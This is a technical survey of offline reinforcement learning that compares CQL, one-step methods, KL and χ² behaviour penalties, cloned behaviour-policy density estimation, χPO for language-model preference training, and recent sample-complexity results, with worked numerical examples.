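CQL breaks several of the assumptions behind this equivalence. One experiment tested whether it still behaves like one-step learning, using random trajectories from a grid with a reward of −10 next to a reward of +1. A random walker near the good cell often enters the bad one, so one-step learning moved away from both. CQL with a coefficient of 10 made the same mistake, but with a small coefficient it behaved like unpenalised Q-learning.

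They repeated this in 100 grids with randomly placed rewards. In states where CQL chose a suboptimal action, they checked how often one-step learning chose the same one. In the vast majority of grids, agreement was well above the 20% expected by chance. But two methods pulled towards the same data would be likely to agree more often than chance anyway, and the test compared only each policy's top action. The original grid is more informative, because agreement there peaked at a coefficient of about 10 and fell when the penalty became very strong. If CQL simply moved from the optimal policy towards the behaviour policy as its coefficient grew, we would not expect it to pass close to the one-step policy on the way.

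Eysenbach and colleagues ran existing implementations of CQL and one-step learning, with their default settings, on four D4RL datasets. The one-step values underestimated the policy's actual returns on all four. This is expected whenever the learned policy is better than π_b, because Q_b predicts the returns of π_b. CQL overestimated returns on two of the four, although Kumar and colleagues had measured underestimates on their Hopper datasets. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that coefficients that work well in practice may be too small for the lower bound to hold.

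The squared distance between CQL's actions and the recorded ones fell during training on all four datasets, although CQL's loss never penalises the actor directly. On the medium-replay data, the distance began to rise again after 500,000 steps. One-step learning ended with distances about a third as large as CQL's. The critic penalty thus restrains the actor, but more loosely than a direct penalty does at these settings.

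### Differences that remain outside the assumptions

CQL's squared-error loss subtracts β(π/π_b − 1) from the target, so π does not cancel at the next backup. CQL's critic therefore still estimates the current policy's values, reduced by the penalty, and can improve over many rounds. Eysenbach and colleagues state that their extended result also holds for squared error, but they omit the proof.

A one-step method can miss the better action, as the earlier two-step example shows. L is worth only 0.1 under the behaviour policy, while R always returns 0.3, so one-step learning ranks R above L at every α. A critic that re-evaluates the improved policy can raise its estimate of L to as much as 1.

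*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) found that one-step methods do very poorly when a good route combines pieces of several mediocre trajectories. In the scores that *Know Your Boundaries* collected for six AntMaze datasets, one-step learning totals 125 and CQL 304. On one medium-sized maze, they score 0 and 61. Some of this gap comes from how the policy is represented. With a more expressive model of π_b, a one-step method reached 215, and replacing Q_b with a critic trained over many steps raised the total to 327. The same replacement raised the total for the locomotion datasets only from 911 to 947, so the difference between the two critics can be easy to miss on those tasks.

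Even when the actor's penalty looks the same, results depend on which policy supplies the next actions for the critic's targets. Choi and colleagues trained chains of four TD3+BC actors, each penalised for its squared distance from the one before, and used only the first to supply those actions. The last actor averaged 79.9, compared with 41.9 for ordinary TD3+BC at the same total penalty strengths. The first actor was only about 9 points behind the last, so it already had most of the gain. Each actor takes a quarter of the total step, so the first stays closer to the data and the critic's targets use more familiar actions. Penalising the later actors for their distance from the first actor instead of from their predecessors made little difference on average.

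## What goes wrong when the behaviour policy must be estimated

The equivalences above assume π_b is known, but in practice a sampled KL penalty needs a model to estimate log π_b(a|s) at whatever action the actor proposes. A common objection to KL penalties is that they can be no better than this model.

### Cloning as density estimation

Researchers usually estimate the behaviour policy by fitting a network, π̂_b, to the recorded actions by maximum likelihood. For each state, the network typically outputs the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian over actions. Wu and colleagues call π̂_b the cloned policy to distinguish it from the true behaviour policy, π_b.

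Substituting the clone for π_b changes the penalty as follows:

−α KL(π‖π̂_b) = −α KL(π‖π_b) + α E[ log( π̂_b(a|s)/π_b(a|s) ) ], with a from π.

In the actor's objective, the log-probability under the cloned behaviour policy, multiplied by α, acts like an addition to the Q-value. If the clone overestimates an action's probability by a factor of 100, this addition is too large by 4.6α. The clone is fitted to recorded actions, but the penalty evaluates it at the actor's actions, so it extrapolates in the same places as the critic.

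Unlike a critic, a density must integrate to one, so a clone that fits the recorded actions well has little probability left for other actions. Kostrikov and colleagues rely on this safeguard when they build a cloned density into their critic. They also warn that some density models still generalise badly, so they use a mixture of Gaussians.

### One bell curve fitted to two peaks

The safeguard fails when the chosen family of distributions cannot fit the data. *BRAC+* (Zhang, Kuppannagari and Prasanna, 2021) gives an example with one action dimension, where 30% of the actions cluster around −2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and 70% cluster around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The maximum-likelihood Gaussian for this mixture has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.89.

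| Action | True density | Density under the fitted Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0.0002 | 0.19 |
| 0.8 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.17 |

The dataset contains almost no actions near zero, but the fitted Gaussian's density there is about a thousand times too high, and higher than at either cluster. At α = 1, this error lowers the actor's penalty for choosing zero by ln 1000, or about 6.9.

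Zhang and colleagues use the mixture to criticise MMD, the sample-based measure in BEAR. The MMD between a narrow bell-curve policy and the data is smallest when the policy's mean is near zero, in the gap. Replacing KL with MMD therefore does not solve the problem, whereas KL with an accurate density heavily penalises a policy centred there.

When a dataset is pooled from several people or programs, its action distribution is likely to have several peaks. Zhang and Kashima argue in *Behavior Estimation from Multi-Source Data for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that methods that ignore this mixture estimate the behaviour policy badly, which impedes policy learning.

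The actor itself can still be Gaussian. *TD3 with Reverse KL Regularizer for Offline Reinforcement Learning from Mixed Datasets* (2022) points out that there is always an optimal deterministic policy, so a single-peaked actor is reasonable even when the behaviour policy has several peaks. The reverse KL matters here because it lets the actor settle on one of those peaks.

The forward KL instead spreads a one-peaked actor over all the peaks, as in weighted cloning. *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes averaged actions in TD3+BC, AWAC and IQL to the same cause. *Score Regularized Policy Optimization through Diffusion Behavior* (2023) finds that a more flexible policy also reduces the problem.

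#### A more flexible clone

BRAC+ replaces the Gaussian clone with a conditional variational autoencoder. This model draws a hidden code z and decodes it into an action, so different codes can produce different clusters. Its exact density is hard to compute, but it has a lower bound:

log π_b(a|s) ≥ E[ log p(a|s, z) ] − KL( q(z|s, a)‖p(z) ), with z from q(z|s, a).

Here p(a|s, z) is the decoder, p(z) is the standard prior over codes, and q(z|s, a) is an encoder that estimates which codes could have produced the action. Substituting the bound into the penalty gives an upper bound on the KL divergence. Given a code, the actor and the decoder are both Gaussian, so the divergence between them can be computed exactly, which makes the estimate less noisy than one based on sampled log-densities.

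Zhang and colleagues argue that the gap between the bound and the true divergence is a constant that the designer can absorb into the permitted threshold. But the gap is an average over the actor's actions, so it can change as the actor changes.

Their average D4RL scores over six single-policy datasets and six mixed datasets are below. The single-policy datasets come from a random or half-trained policy, and the mixed ones combine data from policies of different quality.

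| Method | Single-policy data | Mixed data |
|---|---|---|
| BRAC with a value penalty | 34.0 | 28.9 |
| BEAR | 32.8 | 46.9 |
| CQL | 39.1 | 65.6 |
| BRAC+ | 34.9 | 76.3 |

BRAC+ improves on BRAC almost entirely on mixed data, where a poor clone of the behaviour policy should do the most harm. It also scores higher than CQL there, so BRAC's low scores were not an unavoidable result of penalising the policy. However, BRAC+ also penalises steep slopes in the critic, so the better clone may not explain all of the improvement. In a separate test that kept this slope penalty but replaced KL with MMD, the MMD version did no better than plain behaviour cloning on two datasets that combine medium and expert data.

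The BRAC comparison is evidence against the objection, because the KL penalty worked about as well when estimated with a cloned behaviour policy as with a discriminator. If errors in the clone had done much harm, the discriminator version should have performed better, unless the difficulty of training the discriminator cancelled the gain. But noisy data from one partly trained policy are easy for a Gaussian clone to fit.

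### A clone that is too certain

A clone can also fail by being too narrow. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu et al., 2022) studies agents that start with a few expert demonstrations without rewards and then train online. The agents' objective includes a KL value penalty towards a policy cloned from the demonstrations.

If the actor is a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the clone is a Gaussian with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, then

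KL(π‖π̂_b) = log( σ₀/σ ) + ( σ² + (μ − μ₀)² )/( 2σ₀² ) − ½.

The actor's gradient contains the slope of the clone's log-density, which is −(a − μ₀)/σ₀². Both this slope and the distance term in the KL grow without limit as σ₀ goes to zero. For an action 0.2 away from the clone's mean, the slope has size 20 when the variance is 0.01 and 200 when it is 0.001.

Maximum likelihood fits the clone's variance only in demonstrated states. In other states the variance should be large, because the demonstrations contain no evidence of what the expert would do there. But Rudner and colleagues found that, on a task where a simulated hand opens a door, the cloned network's variance was small near the expert's trajectories and almost zero away from them, and it kept falling as cloning continued. The KL penalty was therefore strongest in states where no data supported the clone's mean.

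#### Changing only the variance

To test the effect on learning, they fixed the clone's mean at a function that achieves 60% of optimal performance and set its variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001 in every state. On simulated locomotion tasks, the KL term, the actor's gradients and the gradients of the critic's loss exploded as the variance shrank. Training became unstable, and returns collapsed or improved more slowly, even though the mean was the same. Still smaller variances caused numerical overflow.

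This experiment shows that a small variance is harmful, but it does not isolate the effect of the variance collapsing away from the data. The distance term depends on α/σ₀², so reducing a constant variance tenfold changes that term exactly as increasing α tenfold would. A smaller α could have offset this change, but no single α can correct a variance that is reasonable in some states and almost zero in others.

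A second experiment, on the door task, comes closer to testing that case. The clones all had the same mean, which by itself succeeded about 80% of the time, but their variances came from different models. With variances from neural networks, including ensembles and networks with dropout, the trained policies reached at most 20% success and eventually got worse. They reached nearly 100% with a variance that grows with distance from the demonstrations.

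#### The proposed repair

That last variance came from a Gaussian process, which predicts an action by comparing the current state with every demonstrated state. When the current state is far from all of them, the variance returns to a large default value, so the penalty weakens and the agent can explore. On the door task, the complete method reached a stable 90% success rate within 100,000 interactions, while AWAC needed four times as many.

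Rudner and colleagues also tried simpler remedies:

- Their cloned networks already had a minimum variance of about 0.01, so a floor alone did not fix the problem. It limits the gradients but still pulls the actor towards poor means.
- An entropy bonus during cloning, which BRAC uses, reduced the collapse, but the variance remained higher near the data than away from it.
- A Laplace distribution has heavier tails, so its slope grows with 1/σ₀ instead of 1/σ₀². It helped slightly on one locomotion task and failed on the hand tasks.

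The Gaussian process becomes slower as the dataset grows. With 1,000 demonstrated steps from HalfCheetah, an epoch of training took 16 seconds, compared with 12 for a network. With 15,000 steps it took 47 seconds, and the computation needed to evaluate the density grows with the square of the number of steps. The method is therefore better suited to a few demonstrations than to the million transitions in a typical offline dataset.

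The result also applies only partly to offline training. An online agent visits states that the demonstrations never reached, and the penalty applies there. In offline training, the actor's objective and the critic's targets both evaluate the penalty at recorded states, which the clone was trained on. Narrow data can still cause problems in those states. Zhang and colleagues report that, on data such as human demonstrations, their constrained training has difficulty converging if the actor starts from random weights, so they first train the actor to match the clone.

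### Diffusion and flow models

More recent methods use generative models that can represent several peaks. One is the diffusion policy, which turns random noise aᴺ into an action a⁰ over N denoising steps.

The penalty in *Behavior-Regularized Diffusion Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, which sums the KL over these steps, compares the actor's whole denoising path with that of a cloned diffusion model. Each step depends only on the result of the one before, so the chain rule for probabilities splits the divergence into a sum:

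The KL divergence between the path of the policy π and the path of the estimated behaviour policy π̂_b is the expected sum of the KL divergences at each step: KL(path of π‖path of π̂_b) = E[ Σ KL( π(aⁿ⁻¹|aⁿ, s)‖π̂_b(aⁿ⁻¹|aⁿ, s) ) ], where the sum runs over n from 1 to N and the expectation is over paths drawn from π.

The starting noise has the same distribution under both policies, so it adds nothing to the KL divergence. Each step is a Gaussian with the same variance σ_n² under both, so its KL term is the squared distance between the two predicted means, divided by 2σ_n². The designer sets these variances in the noise schedule, so they cannot collapse during cloning as Rudner's did, although the predicted means can still be wrong.

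The divergence between the two policies' paths is at least as large as the divergence between their final actions. The excess measures how differently the policies arrive at the same action. The actor can reduce this excess to zero without changing which actions it produces, so penalizing either divergence gives the same optimal policy.

Replacing the diffusion actor with a Gaussian or deterministic one and retuning α usually made training converge faster but often lowered the final score. The method also trains ten critics and subtracts a multiple of their disagreement from the targets, so its overall results do not show the effect of the KL penalty alone.

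#### KL in the latent space of a flow

Xia and Sun (2026), in *Behavior Regularization with Flow Latent Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train a flow model to reproduce the dataset's actions and then freeze it. The flow is an invertible function that turns standard Gaussian noise z into an action. The actor outputs a Gaussian over z, with mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i in dimension i, and the flow converts the sampled z into an action.

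Changing variables from z to actions multiplies the densities of the actor and the clone by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio. The KL divergence between their actions therefore equals the divergence between their noise distributions:

KL = ½ Σ ( σ_i² + μ_i² − 1 − log σ_i² ), summed over the dimensions i.

In the two-cluster example, an increasing flow would send the lowest 30% of the noise to the cluster at −2. Moving the actor's mean from 0 to −1 raises that cluster's share from 30% to 68%, at a KL of 0.5. The KL would be the same if the clusters were ten times further apart. A penalty on squared distance penalises moves to distant clusters more heavily and can leave the actor in the gap between clusters.

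This may be why α = 1 worked on nearly all the OGBench robotics tasks that Xia and Sun tried, although they also credit a rule that samples four candidates and keeps the one with the highest Q-value. Their method succeeded 69% of the time on tasks with two cubes to move, compared with 12% for ReBRAC. ReBRAC did better on the large ant maze, at 81% compared with 75%.

Xia and Sun acknowledge that the penalty is exact only if the flow has learned the data well. The formula gives the exact divergence from the flow's distribution, so any difference between that distribution and π_b causes an error in the penalty.

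### Whether critic penalties avoid the problem

CQL doesn't need a separate model of the behaviour policy, so it avoids a badly fitted Gaussian. It still estimates a density, because the CQL(H) penalty is a behaviour-cloning loss with the critic as the density model. The density can have as many peaks as the network can represent, but it is also affected by training the critic to reduce the Bellman error.

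With continuous actions, CQL also needs a way to sample actions for its log-sum-exp. Kostrikov and colleagues note that CQL draws them from the current policy and reweights them. If few samples land near an overestimated action, the penalty does little to lower that action's Q-value.

The term that raises Q-values has a similar problem. With one recorded action per state, the loss raises the Q-value of that action and may lower the Q-value of another that is almost identical and just as safe. How far the increase spreads to nearby actions depends on how the critic generalises, much as the width of the peak in a cloned behaviour policy depends on the density model.

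Some conservative methods clone the behaviour policy. *Learning from Sparse Offline Datasets via Conservative Density Estimation* (2024) fits a Gaussian and uses its standard deviation to estimate how far the in-distribution region extends, because a single recorded action cannot show this. In the two-cluster example, that standard deviation is 1.89, so regions of that radius around −2 and 2 would cover nearly all of the gap between the clusters.

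A language model computes the exact log-probability of any text it could produce, so a KL penalty towards a reference model does not require density estimation. However, the reference model may still differ from the policy that produced the data.

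## Whether KL is strong enough where the data are thin

Even with an exact density, a KL penalty may be too small at actions that are rare in the data. The penalty grows with the logarithm of an action's rarity, so making an action ten times rarer adds only 2.3α to the penalty for always taking it. The critic's error at that action is not limited in the same way. CQL's penalty rises much faster as actions become rarer, so the two approaches differ in how strong the penalty is as well as where they apply it.

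### The divergence inside CQL

Kumar and colleagues prove that CQL's critic penalty can act like a penalty on the policy. Suppose the critic is a table, μ equals the policy, and training has converged. The policy with the highest estimated value is then the one that maximises

J_D(π) − β/(1 − γ) E[ χ²(π‖π_b) ], where χ²(π‖π_b) = Σ π(a|s) ( π(a|s)/π_b(a|s) − 1 ), summed over all actions a.

J_D(π) is the return π would earn in a model where each recorded action leads to its recorded outcomes in the same proportions as in the data. The penalty term is averaged over the states π visits in that model, so it works like a KL value penalty with the χ² divergence in place of KL. The result holds only roughly for CQL(H), because its μ need not equal the policy.

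A companion theorem limits how far the resulting policy can fall below the behaviour policy, π_b. The sampling error in the policy's estimated return grows with √(χ² + 1) and shrinks with the square root of the number of records per state. The estimated improvement over π_b must be at least β/(1 − γ) times the average χ², because π_b has zero penalty and the chosen policy's penalised score is at least as high. As the policy moves away from the data, the required improvement therefore grows faster than the sampling error that could cancel it.

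### One state with three actions

Suppose three actions make up 60%, 39% and 1% of the data in some state. Their true values are 1.0, 1.2 and 0. The critic is right about the first two but estimates the third at 3.0.

With a KL penalty, the best policy is the exponentially tilted one from earlier. With a χ² penalty, setting the derivatives equal across actions gives

π(a|s)/π_b(a|s) = 1 + ( Q(s, a) − Q̄(s) )/(2α),

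where α is now the coefficient on χ² and Q̄(s) is the average estimate under π_b. (If the right side is negative for some action, that action gets zero probability and the others adjust.) An α of 0.25 for KL and 0.13 for χ² give nearly the same preference between the first two actions, with the second about 1.45 times as likely as the first.

| Policy | First action | Second action | Third action | True expected value |
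|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | 60% | 39% | 1% | 1.068 |
| KL, α = 0.25 | 1.9% | 2.8% | 95.3% | 0.05 |
| χ², α = 0.13 | 37.4% | 54.3% | 8.3% | 1.03 |

The ratio π/π_b grows exponentially with the critic's estimate under a KL penalty and linearly under a χ² penalty. In the next table, only the estimate for the third action changes.

| Estimate for the third action | Its probability under KL | Its probability under χ² |
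|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 95% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 12.1% |

Raising α to 0.87 also reduces the KL policy's use of the third action to about 8%, but the policy then takes the first action more often than the better second one, and its true value is 1.00. A single KL coefficient has to control both the useful shift between common actions and the harmful shift to a rare one. If the critic had correctly valued the third action at 0, the original coefficients would have given policies worth about 1.12 under either penalty.

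Both penalised policies still do worse than the behaviour policy π_b, which has a value of 1.068, and no other choice of α would change that. The estimates and the true values are negatively correlated under π_b, so any shift towards higher estimates lowers the true value.

### How coverage limits the error

The χ² divergence also has a direct connection to estimation error. Define the coverage coefficient of a policy as

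C(π) = E[ π(a|s)/π_b(a|s) ], with a from π, which equals 1 + χ²(π‖π_b).

Always taking the second action has a coefficient of 1/0.39, or 2.6, and always taking the third has one of 100. A smaller number means better coverage. The critic's average error under π is the average under π_b of the error times π/π_b. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

average error under π ≤ √C(π) × (root-mean-square error under π_b).

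In the example, the root-mean-square error is 0.3. The KL policy has C = 91, which allows an average error of up to 2.86, and its actual error is almost exactly that large. The χ² policy has C = 1.7, which allows an average error of at most 0.39.

The penalty has to outweigh this error. After a χ² penalty is subtracted, the most any policy can gain from the critic's errors is their average under π_b plus their variance divided by 4α. With a KL penalty, the limit is α log E[ exp(error/α) ], which is the earlier α log Z(s) with the error in place of the Q-value. In the example, the limits are 0.20 for χ² and 1.85 for KL. A single large error on a rare action enters the χ² limit through its square and the KL limit through its exponential.

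Theorists use coverage to classify guarantees. An algorithm has a single-policy guarantee if the amount of data it needs to match a given policy depends only on how well the data cover that policy. It has only an all-policy guarantee if the amount depends on the worst-covered policy it could have chosen. In the three-action state, the amount would depend on the 2.6 under a single-policy guarantee for always taking the second action, and on the 100 under an all-policy guarantee. Real datasets rarely cover every possible policy well, so all-policy guarantees are often of little use.

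### The case that no KL coefficient is enough

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL-regularised training on fixed data lacks a single-policy guarantee. They study language models, with the prompt as the state and the whole response as the action. The data are n comparisons, each between two responses drawn from π_ref, so the reference policy is also the behaviour policy.

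Their illustration has one prompt and four responses. Response A makes up half the data and has a reward of 0.5. Responses B and C each make up 1/(2n) of the data, where n is the number of comparisons, and D makes up the rest and has a reward of 0. One of B and C has a reward of 1 and the other 0, and the learner has to work out which. At n = 100, there is about a 13% chance that neither B nor C appears in any comparison. The data then fit both possibilities equally well, and the learner may settle on the wrong one.

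A policy learned from these data should still be able to match A, whose coverage coefficient is only 2. But if α is at most 1/(2 log n), the KL policy takes the wrong rare response at least as often as A. With n = 100 and α = 0.1, it takes A 40% of the time and the wrong response 60% of the time, so its reward is about 0.20. It gives A a lower probability than the reference did, even though A is the best response in the data.

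With a larger α, the policy gives more probability to D. At n = 100, the best compromise is an α of about 0.22, where the policy loses 0.08 relative to A, compared with 0.01 for the best χ² coefficient. The KL-penalized policy does improve with more data in this version of the problem, since its loss at the best α shrinks roughly as 1/√n.

A harder version of the problem adds a second prompt, where A is better than the other responses by only about 0.35/log n. No α works well for both prompts, because exploiting this small advantage requires a small α and the first prompt requires a large one. Huang and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 6%, the loss is at least 1/16 for every α up to 1/(2 log n) and at least 0.04/log n for every larger α. Halving a loss proportional to 1/log n requires squaring the amount of data, whereas halving one proportional to 1/√n requires only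 four times as much. Other researchers had proposed adding an imitation term to the KL objective as a remedy, but this fails on the same problem.

The proof is a worst-case argument in which the problem changes with n and the learner breaks a tie the wrong way. It rules out a general guarantee for KL alone, but it gives little indication of how often real datasets contain such a combination of prompts.

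### χPO and the summarisation test

Huang and colleagues' alternative, χPO, is a small change to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. DPO rearranges the formula for the KL-optimal policy to express a response's reward as α log z plus a constant for each prompt, where z = π/π_ref. It then substitutes α log z for the reward when it fits the comparisons. χPO uses α(z + log z) instead.

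The added z comes from a χ² penalty. The logarithm stays because a pure χ² penalty can set a response's probability to exactly zero, and the response's reward can't be recovered from a zero probability. The KL part keeps every probability positive, and it can have any positive weight without weakening the guarantee. For rewards between 0 and R, the KL solution can multiply a response's probability by up to about exp(R/α), while the χPO solution can multiply it by at most about 1 + R/α. At R = 1 and α = 0.1, those limits are about 22,000 and 11.

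Leaving out constants and factors for the reward range and the number of candidate policies, χPO's expected reward falls short of that of any comparison policy with coverage coefficient C by at most

√(C/n) + αC + 1/(αn).

The second term is the performance lost by holding the policy back, and the third is the loss that remains because the policy exploits errors. The best α makes the total proportional to √(C/n), which is a single-policy guarantee, but that α depends on the unknown C of the policy one hopes to match. Setting α proportional to 1/√n doesn't require knowing C, but makes the total proportional to C/√n. One of the factors omitted here is exponential in the reward range, which Huang and colleagues attribute to learning from comparisons.

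They tested χPO on summarizing forum posts, starting from a fine-tuned Pythia model with a billion parameters. GPT-4o compared the resulting summaries with a baseline. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won, averaged over three runs.

| α | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
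| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

With DPO's usual settings (first row), DPO and χPO are indistinguishable given standard errors of 1.3 and 2.1 points. χPO does better with longer training and weaker penalties, where DPO's performance collapses. χPO is therefore less sensitive to poor settings, but its best result is hardly higher than DPO's.

At the same α, χPO has a stronger penalty than DPO because it adds χ² to the KL term, and the χPO policies did stay closer to the reference. Some of DPO's losses might disappear with an α above 0.05, which the table does not include. A comparison at equal KL divergence would show more clearly whether the shape of the penalty matters or only its strength.

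The guarantee also assumes that a single reward for each response explains people's preferences. Huang and colleagues prove that if preferences can be circular, so that people prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, no offline algorithm can have a single-policy guarantee, whatever divergence it uses.

### Reward errors with heavy tails

Rare actions are a particular problem if a few of them have enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study a learned reward equal to the true utility plus an error. This reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy if its probability of exceeding a threshold t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential in t. They prove that some policies then have an arbitrarily high average learned reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference.

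The construction raises the probability of rewards above t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the average reward. Suppose rewards under the reference exceed t with probability 1/t³, and let c = 10.

| Threshold t | Probability under the reference | Probability under the policy | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻² | 0.15 | 10⁵ |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.0003 | 10⁸ |

In the second row, the policy differs from the reference in about one in 100,000 responses, yet its average reward is at least about 10 higher. If the true utility is light-tailed, a KL divergence this small leaves the average utility almost unchanged, so the policy gains reward without becoming more useful. If the reward had an exponential tail, the same construction would need a KL of about 10 at either threshold for the same gain.

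The earlier limits explain the difference. The most a policy can gain from an error, net of the KL penalty, is α log E[ exp(error/α) ], which is infinite at every α if the error has a heavy upper tail. The χ² limit is finite whenever the error has finite variance, as it does in this example. A χ² penalty would therefore prevent this failure, but it would not help if the tail were so heavy that the variance was infinite.

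Kwa and colleagues also prove a result in favour of KL. If error and utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, the average utility of the best KL-penalised policy grows without bound as α goes to zero. They doubt that error and utility are independent in practice.

To see which case applies, they examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The smaller model's scores on 30,000 random token sequences looked roughly normally distributed, as did the larger model's scores on 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The larger model's scores on random sequences were ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with extreme scores and found none worth exploiting. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL of 13.

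These rewards appear to be light-tailed, which suggests but does not prove that their errors are too. Kwa and colleagues also note that their theorem shows only that bad policies with high scores exist, and training may well find policies other than these. A bounded reward function rules out the problem. The result is therefore more a warning about future reward functions than an explanation of failures in current ones.

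### Faster learning with a KL penalty

Several results from 2025 and 2026 seem to support the opposite conclusion. In ordinary offline reinforcement learning, getting within ε of the best return generally takes a number of samples proportional to 1/ε². With a KL penalty, the number can be proportional to 1/ε, in which case ten times the accuracy requires ten times the data instead of a hundred.

The reason is that, in the rearranged objective from earlier, a policy π falls short of the maximum by exactly α KL(π‖π*). If the Q-values contain small errors, this shortfall is about the variance of the errors divided by 2α. The errors shrink as 1/√n, so the shortfall shrinks as 1/n. Without the KL term, the best policy can switch abruptly between two actions with similar values, and the loss is proportional to the error itself.

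*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) shows that using the estimates as they are, with no pessimism, achieves the 1/ε rate for one-step problems. The proof relies on a bound on the ratio between any policy the KL objective could select and the reference. This bound is the same exp(R/α) that Huang and colleagues regard as the weakness of KL. It is constant for a fixed α but can be very large. In the three-action example, with estimates between 0 and 3 and α = 0.25, it is about 160,000.

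The factor grows further when decisions follow one another. Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, analyse tasks with H steps and rewards between 0 and 1. Their first algorithm is ordinary Q-learning with the soft Bellman value in place of the highest next Q-value. With S states, A actions and a coverage coefficient C for the best KL-regularised policy, the data it needs are proportional to

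exp( H(H + 1)/α ) H⁸ S A C/(αε).

C is the largest ratio between how often that policy and the data visit any state-action pair. The exponential comes from the ratio between the learned policy and the optimal one, which could reach exp(2h/α) with h steps left. The proof multiplies these ratios over all H steps, which gives a factor of exp(H(H + 1)/α), or about 10⁴⁸ for ten steps and α = 1. The factor is modest only if α is comparable to H², and the best policy is then so close to the reference that there may be little left to learn.

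The second algorithm removes the factor through pessimism. It subtracts an uncertainty term from its targets, as pessimistic value iteration does, and never lets an estimate fall from one update to the next. With high probability, every estimate then stays at or below the true value. Because the errors all have the same sign, the proof can measure them along the optimal policy's path without likelihood ratios. The requirement falls to H⁷SAC/(αε).

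Hao and colleagues allow the reference policy to differ from the behaviour policy. The data must then contain every action the reference takes in the states that the best KL-regularised policy visits, because that policy gives each of those actions some probability. This requirement is met automatically when the reference policy generated the data.

Replacing KL with another divergence can reduce the need for pessimism. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) studies one-step problems with penalties that average a function f(z) of the ratio z = π/π_b over the data. For KL, it obtains the 1/ε rate using pessimism and single-policy coverage. It needs neither to obtain that rate when f is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature never falls below some positive number. The χ² penalty, f(z) = (z − 1)², meets this condition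 because its curvature is 2 everywhere, whereas the curvature of the KL penalty, f(z) = z log z, is 1/z, which approaches zero as the policy favours an action more. This difference in curvature is also why the third action received 95% of the probability under KL and 8% under χ².

### True reward or reward minus KL

The negative and positive results use different measures of success. Huang and colleagues compare policies by true reward alone, while the fast rates apply to reward minus α times the KL divergence, with α fixed in advance. When α is large, the best policy by this second measure is close to the reference, so it is easier to learn. Hao and colleagues cite this difference in measures to explain why their rate does not contradict the known 1/ε² lower bound, which applies to the return without a KL term.

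A guarantee on reward minus α × KL also gives a guarantee on true reward. If a policy comes within ε of the best regularized score, its true reward is at least that of any comparison policy, minus ε, minus α times the comparison policy's KL divergence from the reference. Reducing the last term to ε requires α = ε/KL. In one-step problems, a pessimistic algorithm that needs C/(αε) samples would then need C × KL/ε², which is the ordinary 1/ε² rate. (C can also change with α, which this calculation ignores.) Without pessimism, the factor exp(R/α) becomes exp(R × KL/ε), so the loss falls only as 1/log n. This has the same form as Huang and colleagues' lower bound for KL.

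KL therefore learns efficiently at a fixed, fairly large α, but has difficulty when α must shrink to match a good policy. For a hospital, similarity to past treatment decisions has no value in itself, so true reward is the appropriate score, and the fast rates are less informative than they seem.

Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, captures both situations in one formula. For discounted tasks with K state-action pairs and H = 1/(1 − γ), every algorithm needs at least on the order of

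K C H³ / ( ε max{ε, α} )

samples on some problems, even when scored on reward minus KL. If α is larger than ε, this gives the fast rate. If α is smaller, it gives 1/ε². *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) has a similar result for one-step problems with S states, where the loss can't shrink faster than √(SC/n) once α is below roughly that size.

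A pessimistic algorithm matches Liu's bound, up to logarithmic factors, when α is at least 1.4H and the data come from a fixed distribution over state-action pairs. This range of α is restrictive. At γ = 0.99, α must be at least 140, although no return can exceed 100. The best policy then at most roughly doubles the probability of any action, so extrapolation is hardly a danger. For smaller α, Liu proves a weaker general bound with H⁴ in place of H³.

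Data from the reference policy itself may cover the best policy less well than this closeness suggests, because small differences between the two policies accumulate over a path when transitions are random. At α = 6H, Liu's guarantee is that events the best policy encounters 1% of the time occur at least 0.006% of the time under the reference. When transitions are deterministic and the number of steps is fixed, no path is more than exp(H/α) times as likely under the best policy as under the reference.

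Liu also shows that KL without pessimism can fail even when measured by the objective it optimises. In the first state of the example, a main action makes up half the data and leads to a good state three times in four. Thousands of rare actions share the other half, and each leads there half the time. The learner sees each rare action about once. Many of those single attempts succeed, and the unpenalised estimate then gives those actions a success probability of one. As a result, the learned policy tends to choose rare actions at least half the time. At γ = 0.99 with 200,000 recorded transitions, the theorem applies to every α up to about 2.8 and gives an expected loss of at least 8.9, compared with a value of about 74 for the main action. The pessimistic algorithm avoids this because one success is weak evidence, so it subtracts a large penalty from the estimated value of those actions.

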